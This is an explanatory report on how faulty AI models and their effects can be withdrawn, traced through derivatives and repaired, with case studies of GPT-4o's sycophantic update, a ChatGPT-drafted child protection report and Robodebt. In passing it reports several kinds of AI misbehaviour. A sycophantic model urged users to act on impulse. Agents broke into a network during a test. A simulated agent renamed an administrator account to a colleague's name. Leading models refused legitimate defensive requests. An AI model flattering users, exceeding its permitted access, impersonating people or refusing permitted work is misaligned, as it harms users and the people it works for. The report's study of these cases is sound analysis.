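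For a hosted model, by contrast, a recall could be nearly complete, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed. An order against an open-weight model would still end the provider's own service in the EU and give law-abiding companies a strong reason to stop using their copies. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum fine under the Commission's powers at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The possibility of an order might have most of its effect before any release, because a developer who faces a possible fine and knows that a recall would mostly fail has good reason to investigate earlier.

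The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It treats them as a fallback and first tries to settle problems through technical discussions with the company (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and a Commission spokesman replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

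By October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described events at AI companies as the first test of the rules. The spokesman had said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies keep their most capable models on servers they control, so even a successful recall there would show little about whether published weights could be recalled. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that a comparable power in the United States was still only a proposal in a bill.

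Developers can also forbid harmful uses in a licence, but they have trouble enforcing its terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese users used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

### Reaching people instead of copies

Once the weights are public, a developer's remaining options mostly depend on other people's cooperation. A warning works if the person holding the copy wants the problem fixed. *Public Safety*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), says that with security flaws, it is easier to prevent a harm the user doesn't want than one the user is trying to cause. A bank that learns of a flaw in its customer service model has good reason to replace the model, while a fraudster can ignore the same warning or learn from it. The developer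 usually doesn't know who has downloaded the model, so it may have to publish the warning where both can read it.

Sites that distribute models can delete copies, and companies that rent out access can do much more. They can block customers, cap requests and filter answers on their own servers, which are most of the measures in O'Brien and colleagues' toolkit. But each company decides for itself. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing, citing rules against political use and impersonation for one of them. It kept hosting models that did essentially the same for Joe Biden.

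Developers cannot watch what happens on private computers, but they may be able to see the consequences. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies collect reports from security firms, governments and community groups about how attackers operate, as other companies already do for cyberattacks. In their hypothetical case of the raised request limit, the company learned of the attacks from journalists. Detecting misuse this way may help somebody stop the person using the model, and it shows which targets need protection, but it doesn't disable the model.

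Strengthening those targets is the most promising remaining measure, because it works no matter how many copies exist. Once a company repairs a security hole, attackers cannot use it, whatever model they have. Open models trail closed ones, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. But the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months by mid-2026, and many organisations take longer than that to replace old software.

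Defenders can use the open model as well. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model, and attackers use it to write instructions that defeat the filters on a rival company's hosted model. The rival has to shut its own model down. It then uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences and restores the service.

Some targets are much harder to strengthen. A company can update its servers overnight, but nobody can prepare people that quickly for a phone call in a relative's cloned voice.

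### The case for publishing anyway

Open release also makes some kinds of correction easier. NTIA argues that open weights let more people examine a model, including academics and independent auditors who would otherwise need the developer's permission. They can check the company's safety claims, find vulnerabilities and test repairs. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the most advanced of its time. AISI also uses open weights in some of its research.

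In the formula's terms, publication can shorten the time to detect a fault while increasing residual exposure. This may be a good trade-off for an accidental fault, because many people are looking for it and most users will want the fix. It is a much worse trade-off for a dangerous ability, because the people who would misuse it won't install the fix.

Users can also roll back an open-weight model themselves. AISI counts it as a benefit that the provider cannot change or withdraw such a model once somebody is using it. Customers of Fable 5 lost access in June 2026 because of a dispute they had no part in, while a company running an open-weight model itself would have kept access. If a developer's latest update is faulty, as GPT-4o's was in 2025, a user who has kept the earlier weights can return to them without waiting for the developer.

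Defenders sometimes need a model that its provider will not restrict. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during a test in July 2026, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because the leading US models refused too many of its requests, according to the senators' letter. The senators were arguing that heavy restrictions on US models push customers towards Chinese ones, but the incident also shows that safeguards against attackers can obstruct the people responding to an attack.

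The most important argument for open release is that publishing a model adds little risk if several similar models are already available, and withdrawing it would remove little. NTIA recommended judging open models by this added, or marginal, risk. In 2024 it found that no model, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than public sources did, although it warned that future models might.

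Marginal risk is a sensible test, but the answer depends on which model the release is compared with. GLM-5.2 is a fairer comparison for Kimi K3 than the best US models, because people could already download it, whereas the companies behind the US models can monitor customers, block them and withdraw access. Kimi K3 was well behind the US models in the cybersecurity tests, but it got six steps further than GLM-5.2 through the simulated attack. By that measure, its release added some risk, and Moonshot cannot now take the release back.

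Restraint by one developer may also achieve little if another goes ahead. Özcan and colleagues note that the industry has no common standard, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A developer who holds back therefore accepts the drawbacks of waiting without any assurance that the ability will stay out of circulation. Still, publishing too early is harder to correct than waiting too long, because the company must rely on strangers to delete their copies. A company that has been too cautious can publish the weights next month, having lost a month of research and use.

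## Can a flaw be traced through fine-tuned copies?

Every exact copy of a published model has the same weights, so a developer who finds a flaw in one copy knows that all of them have it. But many people who download a model make derivatives of it by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models, compressing it or training another model on its outputs. To trace a flaw through derivatives, investigators have to find out which models came from the faulty one, and then which of those still have the flaw.

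### What a derivative inherits

Much of what a model has learned survives fine-tuning, including its mistakes. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) compared the base model Qwen-2.5-7B with a version tuned to follow instructions. On 40 multiple-choice questions that the base model consistently got wrong, the tuned version gave the same wrong answer to 39, and an unrelated model did so for 10. Zhang and colleagues had picked questions whose answers were likely to persist, so the result overstates how well a typical error survives. On 40 random questions, the tuned version agreed with the base model on 32 and the unrelated model agreed on 21.

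Fine-tuning has a less predictable effect on safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public relatives of two small models with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average, but one was 14.2 points worse and another 6.2 points better. That average includes the original model from before instruction tuning, and without it the drop is about 3.1 points. Fine-tunes of the other model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no average drop in safety.

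*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Safety scores varied even between versions that differed only in the random seed used for training. A developer therefore cannot test one derivative and assume the others behave the same way.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, the safeguards against toxic text weakened, with test scores worsening until they settled near the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60% and 62% for one model. The paper argues that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. That is a good argument about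 deliberate misuse, but a company that installs the merged model may be relying on the tuned model's safeguards.

Compression stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions about people of different ages, religions and other groups. The right answer was always that there wasn't enough information. After compression from 16 bits to 3, the models gave some stereotyped answers to 6% to 21% of the questions they had never answered that way before. Compression also weakened existing biases. On questions where the models had nearly always chosen the stereotype, the rate of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71%.

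Routine quality checks can miss changes in bias caused by compression. When Rath and Maliakkal compressed the model Mistral-7B to 4 bits, its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 2.8%, but 5.6% of the questions it had previously answered without bias were affected. *QuantiBias* (2026) instead reports that compression leaves scores on refusal and multiple-choice bias tests unchanged, and that these tests miss bias in what a model writes freely. The two studies disagree about multiple-choice tests, but on either account investigators have to test the compressed model itself and should include open-ended questions.

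### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can also train a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model has written. If the teacher has a flaw, the obvious precaution is to read the text and remove anything that expresses it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can survive this precaution, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

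1. Tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that harmful traits can spread this way too, and it extends the finding to models that process images. In those experiments, the effect grew as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

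Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights toward the teacher's, so the student acquires the trait. They found no transfer between models that started from independent weights. If that were a strict rule, investigators could ignore every student built on a different base model.

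It is not a strict rule. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had none.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
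|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base makes strong transfer far more likely, but a different base doesn't rule transfer out.

The effect may also be easy to disrupt. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a smaller model. In Nief and colleagues' work, the effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% with no system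 prompt. The untrained rate was 8.9%.

An investigator therefore cannot rule out an inherited flaw by reading the student's training data, because the data may contain no suspicious examples. Tang and colleagues made up lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists still produced 40–92% of the transfer in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another.

A record of which model wrote the data is more useful. Investigators can then look for the teacher's flaw in the student's behaviour, using both the system prompt from training and others. They should also look for similar flaws, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student can pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. Most of this research concerns harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, so it is still unclear how often serious flaws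 spread this way in practice.

### The family tree on Hugging Face

The largest public record of which model came from which is on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models that the site then listed. It links models using the tags uploaders add to declare that they fine-tuned, compressed, merged or added an adapter to an existing model.

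One family starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, 13 of them by compression, and only two of those eighteen had derivatives of their own. Many families are similarly broad and shallow, but some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that models at least two steps removed from an original account for 7% of downloads on the site. An investigator who contacted only the makers of direct derivatives would miss these more distant models.

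A model's main documentation is its model card, and a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A warning the original developer adds to the parent's card may therefore never appear on the derivative's.

The licence also changed in 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, usually to a less restrictive one. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of Gemma's terms. But derivatives of Gemma models that change licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which do not contain those terms, including the restrictions on use. A developer who relied on licence terms to trace derivatives could lose track of them after one generation.

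The tree also has large gaps. If an uploader leaves out the tag, the model looks unrelated to its parent. The tags Laufer and colleagues used don't cover models trained on another model's outputs, and private copies don't appear in the tree. Casper and colleagues point out that even when the whole lineage is visible, it may run through several developers in different countries, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a harm.

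### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Researchers have followed withdrawn datasets for longer than withdrawn models, and people copy and modify both in much the same way. For example, the creators of MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs, took it down, but *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found that people were still downloading it from a file-sharing site and that other researchers' derivatives were also openly available.

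Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined three withdrawn image datasets: MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Tiny Images. According to the summary in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC remained widely available through file sharing and as derivatives. Months after the withdrawals, researchers had used the datasets hundreds of times in published papers. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes that the derivatives had also lost some of the originals' warnings. Model cards similarly get shorter from parent model to fine-tuned copy.

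Visible use may eventually decline. Earlier researchers had found 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four as of December 2022. But that search used the dataset's name, so it could have missed renamed copies, just as a search for WizardLM-2 would have missed the copy that OctoAI offered under another name.

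*Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that withdrawing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems and makes the data harder for researchers to study. Taking down a model can similarly deprive outside investigators of the original they need to compare with its fine-tuned copies. A developer who takes a model down should therefore keep the weights and training records and give investigators access to them.

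### Testing whether two models are related

When nobody has declared a model's parent, investigators can look for statistical traces of that parent in the model. The method depends on what they can access.

Anyone with both models' weights can compare the internal units that process information. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have similar units in the same positions, but fine-tuning mostly leaves units where they were. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matches occupy the same positions.

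Another test uses the order of the training data. Models memorize recent examples better than early ones, so Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, check whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to examples that came later in the original's training. Because developers normally shuffle their data, an independent model should show no such pattern.

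Investigators who can only query a suspected copy have to compare its answers with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give several models the same random snippets of text and record the next word or part of a word that each predicts. They classify the suspect as a derivative if it agrees with the proposed parent significantly more often than with any of several unrelated control models. Zhang and colleagues instead use the original's unusual wrong answers as a fingerprint, because its derivatives tend to share them.

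| Test | Access needed | Result | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Identified all 69 related pairs among 210 | Rearranging the units; a second version of the test withstands this but gives no exact error rate |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The original's training data in order, and the suspect's word probabilities | For all but six of over 40 fine-tunes, a chance of about one in 100 million or less that an unrelated model would match so well | Missing training records, or data in a non-random order |
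| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, possible parents and controls | Found 80–90% of derivatives; 90–95% of its matches were correct | Heavy retraining, unsuitable controls, or deliberate changes to the answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | The original's word probabilities and the suspect's written answers | Found 87.8% of derivatives while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated models | Deliberate retraining on similar questions, or a suspect that handles multiple choice badly |

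These figures come from different sets of models, and tests that compare answers are sensitive to the test conditions. When Zhang and colleagues tried Nikolić and colleagues' test on their own models, it found only 19.4% of derivatives at a 1% false-positive rate. Much of the problem was that base models and chat models expect prompts in different formats. When every model got the same format, the best of the older tests found 81.6%. Kuditipudi and colleagues found a more basic problem with comparing answers, which is that separately trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

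Tests that use weights are stronger, but not all of them still work after extensive fine-tuning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two older weight-based fingerprints weakened on some fine-tuned models, while a newer method still gave nearly perfect matches. Zhu and colleagues' test is designed to count a student as independent of its teacher if the two started from different weights. If both came from the same base model, the test would show that they are related but not that one had trained on the other's outputs.

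Even a small false-positive rate produces many wrong matches in a search of a large site. Suppose 500 of 100,000 public models are derivatives of a faulty one. With Zhang and colleagues' error rates, a search would find 439 of them but also flag 995 unrelated models, so more than two-thirds of the matches would be wrong. The test takes less than a minute per model, which makes it practical for a first search. Investigators can then compare the weights of the flagged models. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their scores as the only basis for enforcement.

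### What an investigator can deliver

Investigators can produce a partial list of affected models. The list should distinguish between models declared to be derivatives, models confirmed as derivatives by comparing weights, and models that only give similar answers. It should also record which models the investigators have tested for the flaw itself, since a derivative may have lost it. A company that searches its own servers, as OpenAI did for derivatives of one of its research models, can also use its internal training records.

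Investigators can publish a test for the flaw for everyone the list misses. The test must specify the prompts, what counts as a failure and how many times to repeat the prompts. Users should run it on the exact file they have deployed, after any compression, and with their own system prompt. Owners of private copies that no search would find can then check for the flaw themselves, if they want to know about it. If the flaw is a dangerous ability, the prompts may also help people who want to use that ability, so investigators may have to share them only with hosting companies and known users.

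In some cases the developer can supply a repair along with the test. Han and Takahashi used an instruction-tuned model to build a small add-on that strengthens safeguards in other models from the same base, without retraining each one. It raised the average safety score of the Llama relatives by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 they had lost. On Qwen models, the safety gains came with a larger increase in needless refusals and a larger loss of general ability. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the add-on would resist a determined attacker.

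Finally, investigators can estimate how many public derivatives the list misses by testing a random sample of models with no declared parent. If *p* is the true share of derivatives among them, Zhang and colleagues' error rates give:

share flagged = 0.878*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)

Suppose there are 100,000 such models and the test flags 40 in a sample of 1,000. Then *p* is about 3.5%, which suggests roughly 3,500 undeclared derivatives. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 2,000 to 5,000, and the error rates may differ for other kinds of model. The estimate leaves out private copies, which investigators cannot sample, and the report should list their number as unknown.

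## What is left to repair when people have already acted on AI outputs?

Even if investigators found and replaced every copy and derivative of a faulty model, people would still have the letters, diagnoses and court reports they had written with its help. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has the same problem, because it can replace the model in a day but people will still have the advice the old one gave them.

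### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 was technically a successful rollback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too agreeable, to the point of fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it started returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

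OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. The second, three days later, was more detailed. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

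Willison (2025) found the first account thin but compared the second to a good outage postmortem. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and OpenAI acknowledged that many people now ask it for deeply personal advice and that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress." But, as is usual in outage postmortems, neither account mentions any attempt to find or contact people who had used the model in the meantime. OpenAI's promises to communicate better concern future updates.

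Suppose someone resigned that Saturday because the model had praised the idea. By Tuesday the model was giving more balanced answers, but the resignation still stood, and the person had no particular reason to ask again.

It is also doubtful that the previous version was safe for everyone. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling e-mails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one had before. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These figures are not limited to the April update, so they don't measure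 the harm done in those few days.

### Who knows that somebody relied on an answer?

An AI company that keeps its users' questions and the answers can see both, but it usually can't see what a user did next and may first learn of it from a lawyer. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (July 2026) describes one allegation of harm to a user.

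Tracing reliance is harder still when the user works for an organisation and the answer is about somebody else. Each party then has a different part of the story:

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | The prompt, the answer and the model version | Where the text went and what anyone decided because of it |
| The user's employer | The finished document, and perhaps that the user visited the AI company's website | Which passages the model wrote, and from what prompt |
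| The person the document describes | The decision | That anyone used a model |

### A report to the Children's Court

A case in the Australian state of Victoria shows how hard it is to put these parts together. The fullest account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the state's privacy regulator.

In about September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court, which had to decide whether a young child needed protection. The parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later counted the same doll in the parents' favour, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided.

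The worker's manager signed off the report. About a week after the department submitted it, one of the department's lawyers read it on the day of another hearing and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department arranged with the court to withdraw the report and submit a new one, and told the people affected. The errors had not changed any decision about the child. Several people had a chance to catch the errors before they affected a decision, which is not the case when an AI agent acts without a person deciding.

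OpenAI could not have prevented this with a rollback, because the problem was that the worker had used ChatGPT for a task it was unfit for, not that a release was bad. The new report also couldn't undo everything. OVIC found it more likely than not that the worker had typed in the family's names and other details, which put that information under OpenAI's control. The parents and the child's carer described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they learned of this.

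The worker admitted using ChatGPT for other documents too, so the department began a look-back review, a search through past outputs or decisions for everyone a fault may have affected. The worker claimed to have used ChatGPT regularly for about a month, but colleagues thought it was three or four months or longer. To be safe, the department reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. Senior child protection staff compared the files with the official practice manual. They also had concerns about the unit's other risk assessments, so they looked for closed cases that needed further action because of either ChatGPT or poor work in general.

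They found 100 cases with signs of ChatGPT use, such as American spelling, strangely sophisticated language and glowing descriptions of parents. But they often couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or an ordinary lapse had produced a bad passage, and they sometimes disagreed. A search based on style can also miss a plainly written error. The true number of cases could therefore be lower or higher than 100.

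The reviewers concluded that none of these cases had distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the original report had. OVIC agreed, but it had seen only nine examples, which the department supplied, so its agreement is weak evidence about the other 91.

Nobody could establish what staff had typed into ChatGPT, because the department's logs recorded who had visited the website but not the prompts or answers. The worker had resigned, which limited further questioning. The review also covered only one unit, although nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When the department emailed them to ask for examples of how they used such tools, ten replied. The department still called the court report an isolated incident, though it had no way of knowing whether it was.

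OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026. The block reduced the chance of new errors but could not correct errors already made.

### Unwinding Robodebt

Correcting decisions takes much longer when there are hundreds of thousands of them, even if the fault is easy to describe. An example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare, which used a simple automated calculation rather than a language model.

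Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, typically a year. The scheme spread the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received welfare for the other half. The year's total is A$26,000, so the calculation assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing. The person seems to have hidden income while on welfare. The scheme issued debts to people who could not explain the discrepancy.

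The Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) states that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

*Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, describes the search for affected people. Services Australia, which pays welfare, had never marked which debts relied on averaging, so its staff had to examine debts one at a time. Averaging produces the same income figure for consecutive fortnights, so staff started with debts in which at least 90% of the consecutive figures were identical, then moved on to debts less likely to have relied on averaging.

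They had assessed 96% of the debts by the end of February 2020. Services Australia eventually counted 525,648 debts that involved averaging, about 70% of all those raised. In June 2020 it estimated that it might have missed another 2,000 to 6,000, and by October it had found 113 of these.

On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund the debts, including interest and fees. It also cancelled whatever people still owed. Most people had their refunds or cancellations by November 2020, a year after the scheme stopped and more than five years after it began.

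Compensation has taken much longer. A court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, but a public inquiry then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. RNZ (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

Only people who registered for the new robodebt settlement can receive money, and SBS reports that about 125,000 did. They can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their circumstances, or an individual assessment that may bring more. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish in March 2027 and the individual ones to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026).

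The Robodebt compensation also needed new laws, because under the usual rules the government could have taxed it or counted it as income when calculating people's welfare. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* describes these laws.

Money did not reverse the worst of the harm. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The new settlement covers people close to those who died, if the death caused them a recognised psychiatric illness, but Beach thinks no sum could be adequate for the suffering. The inquiry found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

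### How to carry out a look-back review

The Victorian and Robodebt reviews, including their mistakes, suggest the following procedure.

1. Define the faulty period and conditions. Services Australia at first left out debts from Robodebt's first year, before the online system launched, and others that its computers had failed to pick up. Adding them in February 2020 brought in more than 97,000 averaged debts. Sometimes the law supplies a date. Anderson (2023), in *Accountability in Action*, examines a different error in welfare calculations, which affected payments before the law changed on 7 December 2020. For the GPT-4o update the dates are known, but investigators would also have to decide which conversations matter. Somebody who asked for a recipe probably needs no follow-up.

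2. Find the outputs. If a company has logs, it can search them by date and model version. It can also put the old prompts to the repaired model and see which answers change, much as Brown and Patterson's e-mail server replayed users' requests after a repair. But a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one changed answer proves little. Without logs, investigators have to look for traces such as Robodebt's identical fortnights. They should also check a random sample of the files they have passed over, to estimate how many they missed. Some faults are much easier to count: Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* puts the number of job seekers whose payments a system had wrongly cancelled without considering their circumstances at exactly 964.

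3. Find who relied on them. Investigators need to follow each document to the courts, agencies and people who used it. About 1,400 people had appealed against averaged debts to a tribunal, which had relied on averaging in its own decisions. In August 2020 Services Australia was telling staff that such people would get no refund, because it couldn't change a tribunal's decision. They were worse off for having appealed.

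4. Rank the cases by severity and by what can still be changed. A misleading risk assessment for a hearing on Thursday comes before an equally bad one in a case that closed last year, because the court can still disregard it. Services Australia gave priority to some people who needed an advance on their welfare payments, which the law denied them while they owed a debt.

5. Correct the outputs and their effects. The correction may be a new document, a new decision or a refund. Until it is ready, the organisation should suspend any action that relies on the output. Services Australia kept collecting each debt until staff had classified it, and explained that its system couldn't easily freeze only Robodebt debts. Manthorpe thought it should have been able to freeze them all at once, since briefly pausing a valid debt does far less harm than collecting an unlawful one. Acting before investigating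 still makes sense here, because a pause is easy to reverse.

6. Follow up. In late 2020, 54 former welfare recipients who had been making voluntary repayments had neither stopped nor collected their refunds. Services Australia had to chase them with letters and text messages. Manthorpe also recommended writing to people whose debts did *not* qualify, so that they would know the outcome and could challenge it. When to send the first notice is a separate question, since the organisation may not yet know whom the fault affected.

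For a consumer chatbot, the hardest part of the repair will usually be finding who relied on an answer. OpenAI could search its conversations for people who talked about resigning, but it would have to ask them whether they had actually quit.

### Keeping logs or deleting them

Most of these steps are easier if somebody has kept detailed records. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and discovers a fault on its 90th day, only about a third of the affected conversations remain. If the Australian government had deleted Robodebt records after four years, it would have lost some of the earliest ones before the scheme stopped.

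But a log complete enough to find every mistake also contains every secret users typed in. In the Victorian case, a record of the prompts would have shown what the worker disclosed, but OVIC objected to OpenAI having that information. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) warns that such tools probably store the information outside Victoria, often in places without equivalent privacy laws. The longer a company keeps a conversation, the more time someone has to steal or misuse it.

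Removing names from the logs is a poor compromise. OVIC points out that the remaining details may still identify a person, and without names it is harder to contact the people who need a correction.

A better option is to delete the conversations on schedule but keep a much smaller record for longer. An organisation could note in each case file which model staff used, on what date, and for which document. Manthorpe thought Services Australia should have recorded how it calculated each debt, which would have added little private information to files that already listed people's incomes. With such notes, reviewers in Victoria would have known which of the 796 cases to read first. The notes would not have included the prompts, and a worker who wanted to hide the use of ChatGPT could have left it out.

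An AI company could similarly record which accounts used which version of a model and when. It could then send everyone affected a notice inside the chatbot, like the apology that Brown and Patterson's server left in people's mailboxes, without reading or keeping any conversations. Most recipients would have come to no harm, and many would ignore the notice. But it would give someone who had just resigned on the model's advice a reason to reconsider, perhaps while their employer would still take them back.

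Some investigations will need the conversations themselves. When a company discovers a fault, it can stop deleting conversations from the affected dates, let only the investigators read them, and delete them when the review ends. This means keeping some conversations that users have asked it to erase. The company should decide beforehand which faults are serious enough to justify that, and tell users about this policy before they start a conversation.

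## What can be recovered after an AI agent has acted?

A lawyer caught the errors in the Children's Court report before they affected a decision, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone reads what it has done. Several agent products offer to restore an earlier state, but how much they can recover depends on which state they saved.

### Three meanings of "undo"

Suppose an agent working for a small company changes a price in a file, emails an invoice to a customer, and deletes the account of a second customer who seems to have left. The company then discovers that the price was wrong, which makes the invoice wrong too, and that the second customer had not left.

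The agent's working memory is the easiest thing to restore. This is the text the model reads before each step, including its instructions and the results of earlier actions, and the company running the agent can cut it back to any earlier point. Files and databases are harder to restore because someone must have kept a copy. Effects on outside people and systems are harder still to reverse, since the company has no access to, for example, the inbox of a customer the agent has emailed.

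| The agent's action | Cut back its working memory | Restore the company's files and databases | Deal with outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the price | The wrong price stays in the file | The old price returns | Tell anyone who has already relied on the wrong price |
| Sends the invoice | The customer still has it | The company's books no longer show it, but the customer still has it | Send a credit note and a new invoice |
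| Deletes the account | The account is still gone | The account returns if a backup survives | Apologise for the interruption |

Restoring only the agent's memory, or only the systems it changed, can leave things more confused than before. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Rolling back only the agent's memory to before the mistake would leave the account with the wrong name and remove the agent's only record of having changed it.

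### Reversible, compensable and irreversible

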